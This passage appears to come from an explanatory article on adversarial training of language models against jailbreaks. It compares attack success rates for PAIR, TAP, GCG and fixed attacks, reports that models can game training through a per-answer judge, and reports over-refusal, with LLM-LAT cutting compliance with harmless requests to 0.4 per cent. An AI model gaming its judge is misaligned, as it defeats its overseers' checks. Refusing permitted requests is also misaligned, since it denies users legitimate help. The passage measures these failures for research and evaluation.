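| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive rewriting (PAIR) | Adaptive rewriting (TAP) | Adaptive unreadable text (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

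Every model looks safer under the fixed attacks than under the adaptive ones. AdvGame did worst against attacks written in unreadable text, which its own attacker never learned to produce.

The learning attacker explains only part of AdvGame's improvement. On a benchmark of disguised requests, 8.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the full method, 16.6 per cent against a version whose attacker did not learn, and 30.8 per cent against a version whose judge scored answers one at a time. Paulus and colleagues think such scores are easier for the models to exploit, so they can game adversarial training through the judge.

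Both methods can make models refuse harmless requests. AdvGame lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent on one benchmark, though it raised it from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent on another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report a much larger drop with an earlier method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but cut its compliance with harmless requests from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

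### What a passed test rules out

Estimating the rate of harm in use from an attack's success rate requires knowing how often the inputs it uses occur. Uesato and colleagues could do this because they knew how often each starting situation occurs, but nobody knows how often users will write each request that an attacker model invents. A success rate of 7.2 per cent means about 7 harmful answers per million requests if attacks like PAIR make up one request in 10,000, and 720 if they make up one in 100.

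The success rate also depends on how researchers run and score the attack. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time against their 7-billion-parameter model, half the rate that Paulus and colleagues measured. The two groups also measured different rates for the model before adversarial training, 30.5 and 45.0 per cent, so much of the difference probably comes from the test rather than the defence.

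Tests that find no failures can prove less when an adversary chooses the situations than when they are chosen at random. In the example with easy and hard situations, suppose 1,000 weighted tests find no failure. A developer who doesn't trust the predictor has to allow for failures in the easy situations, which received only half the tests. The 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate at about 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent after 1,000 random tests. A search that runs only the highest-rated situations gives no bound on the failure rate in the others.
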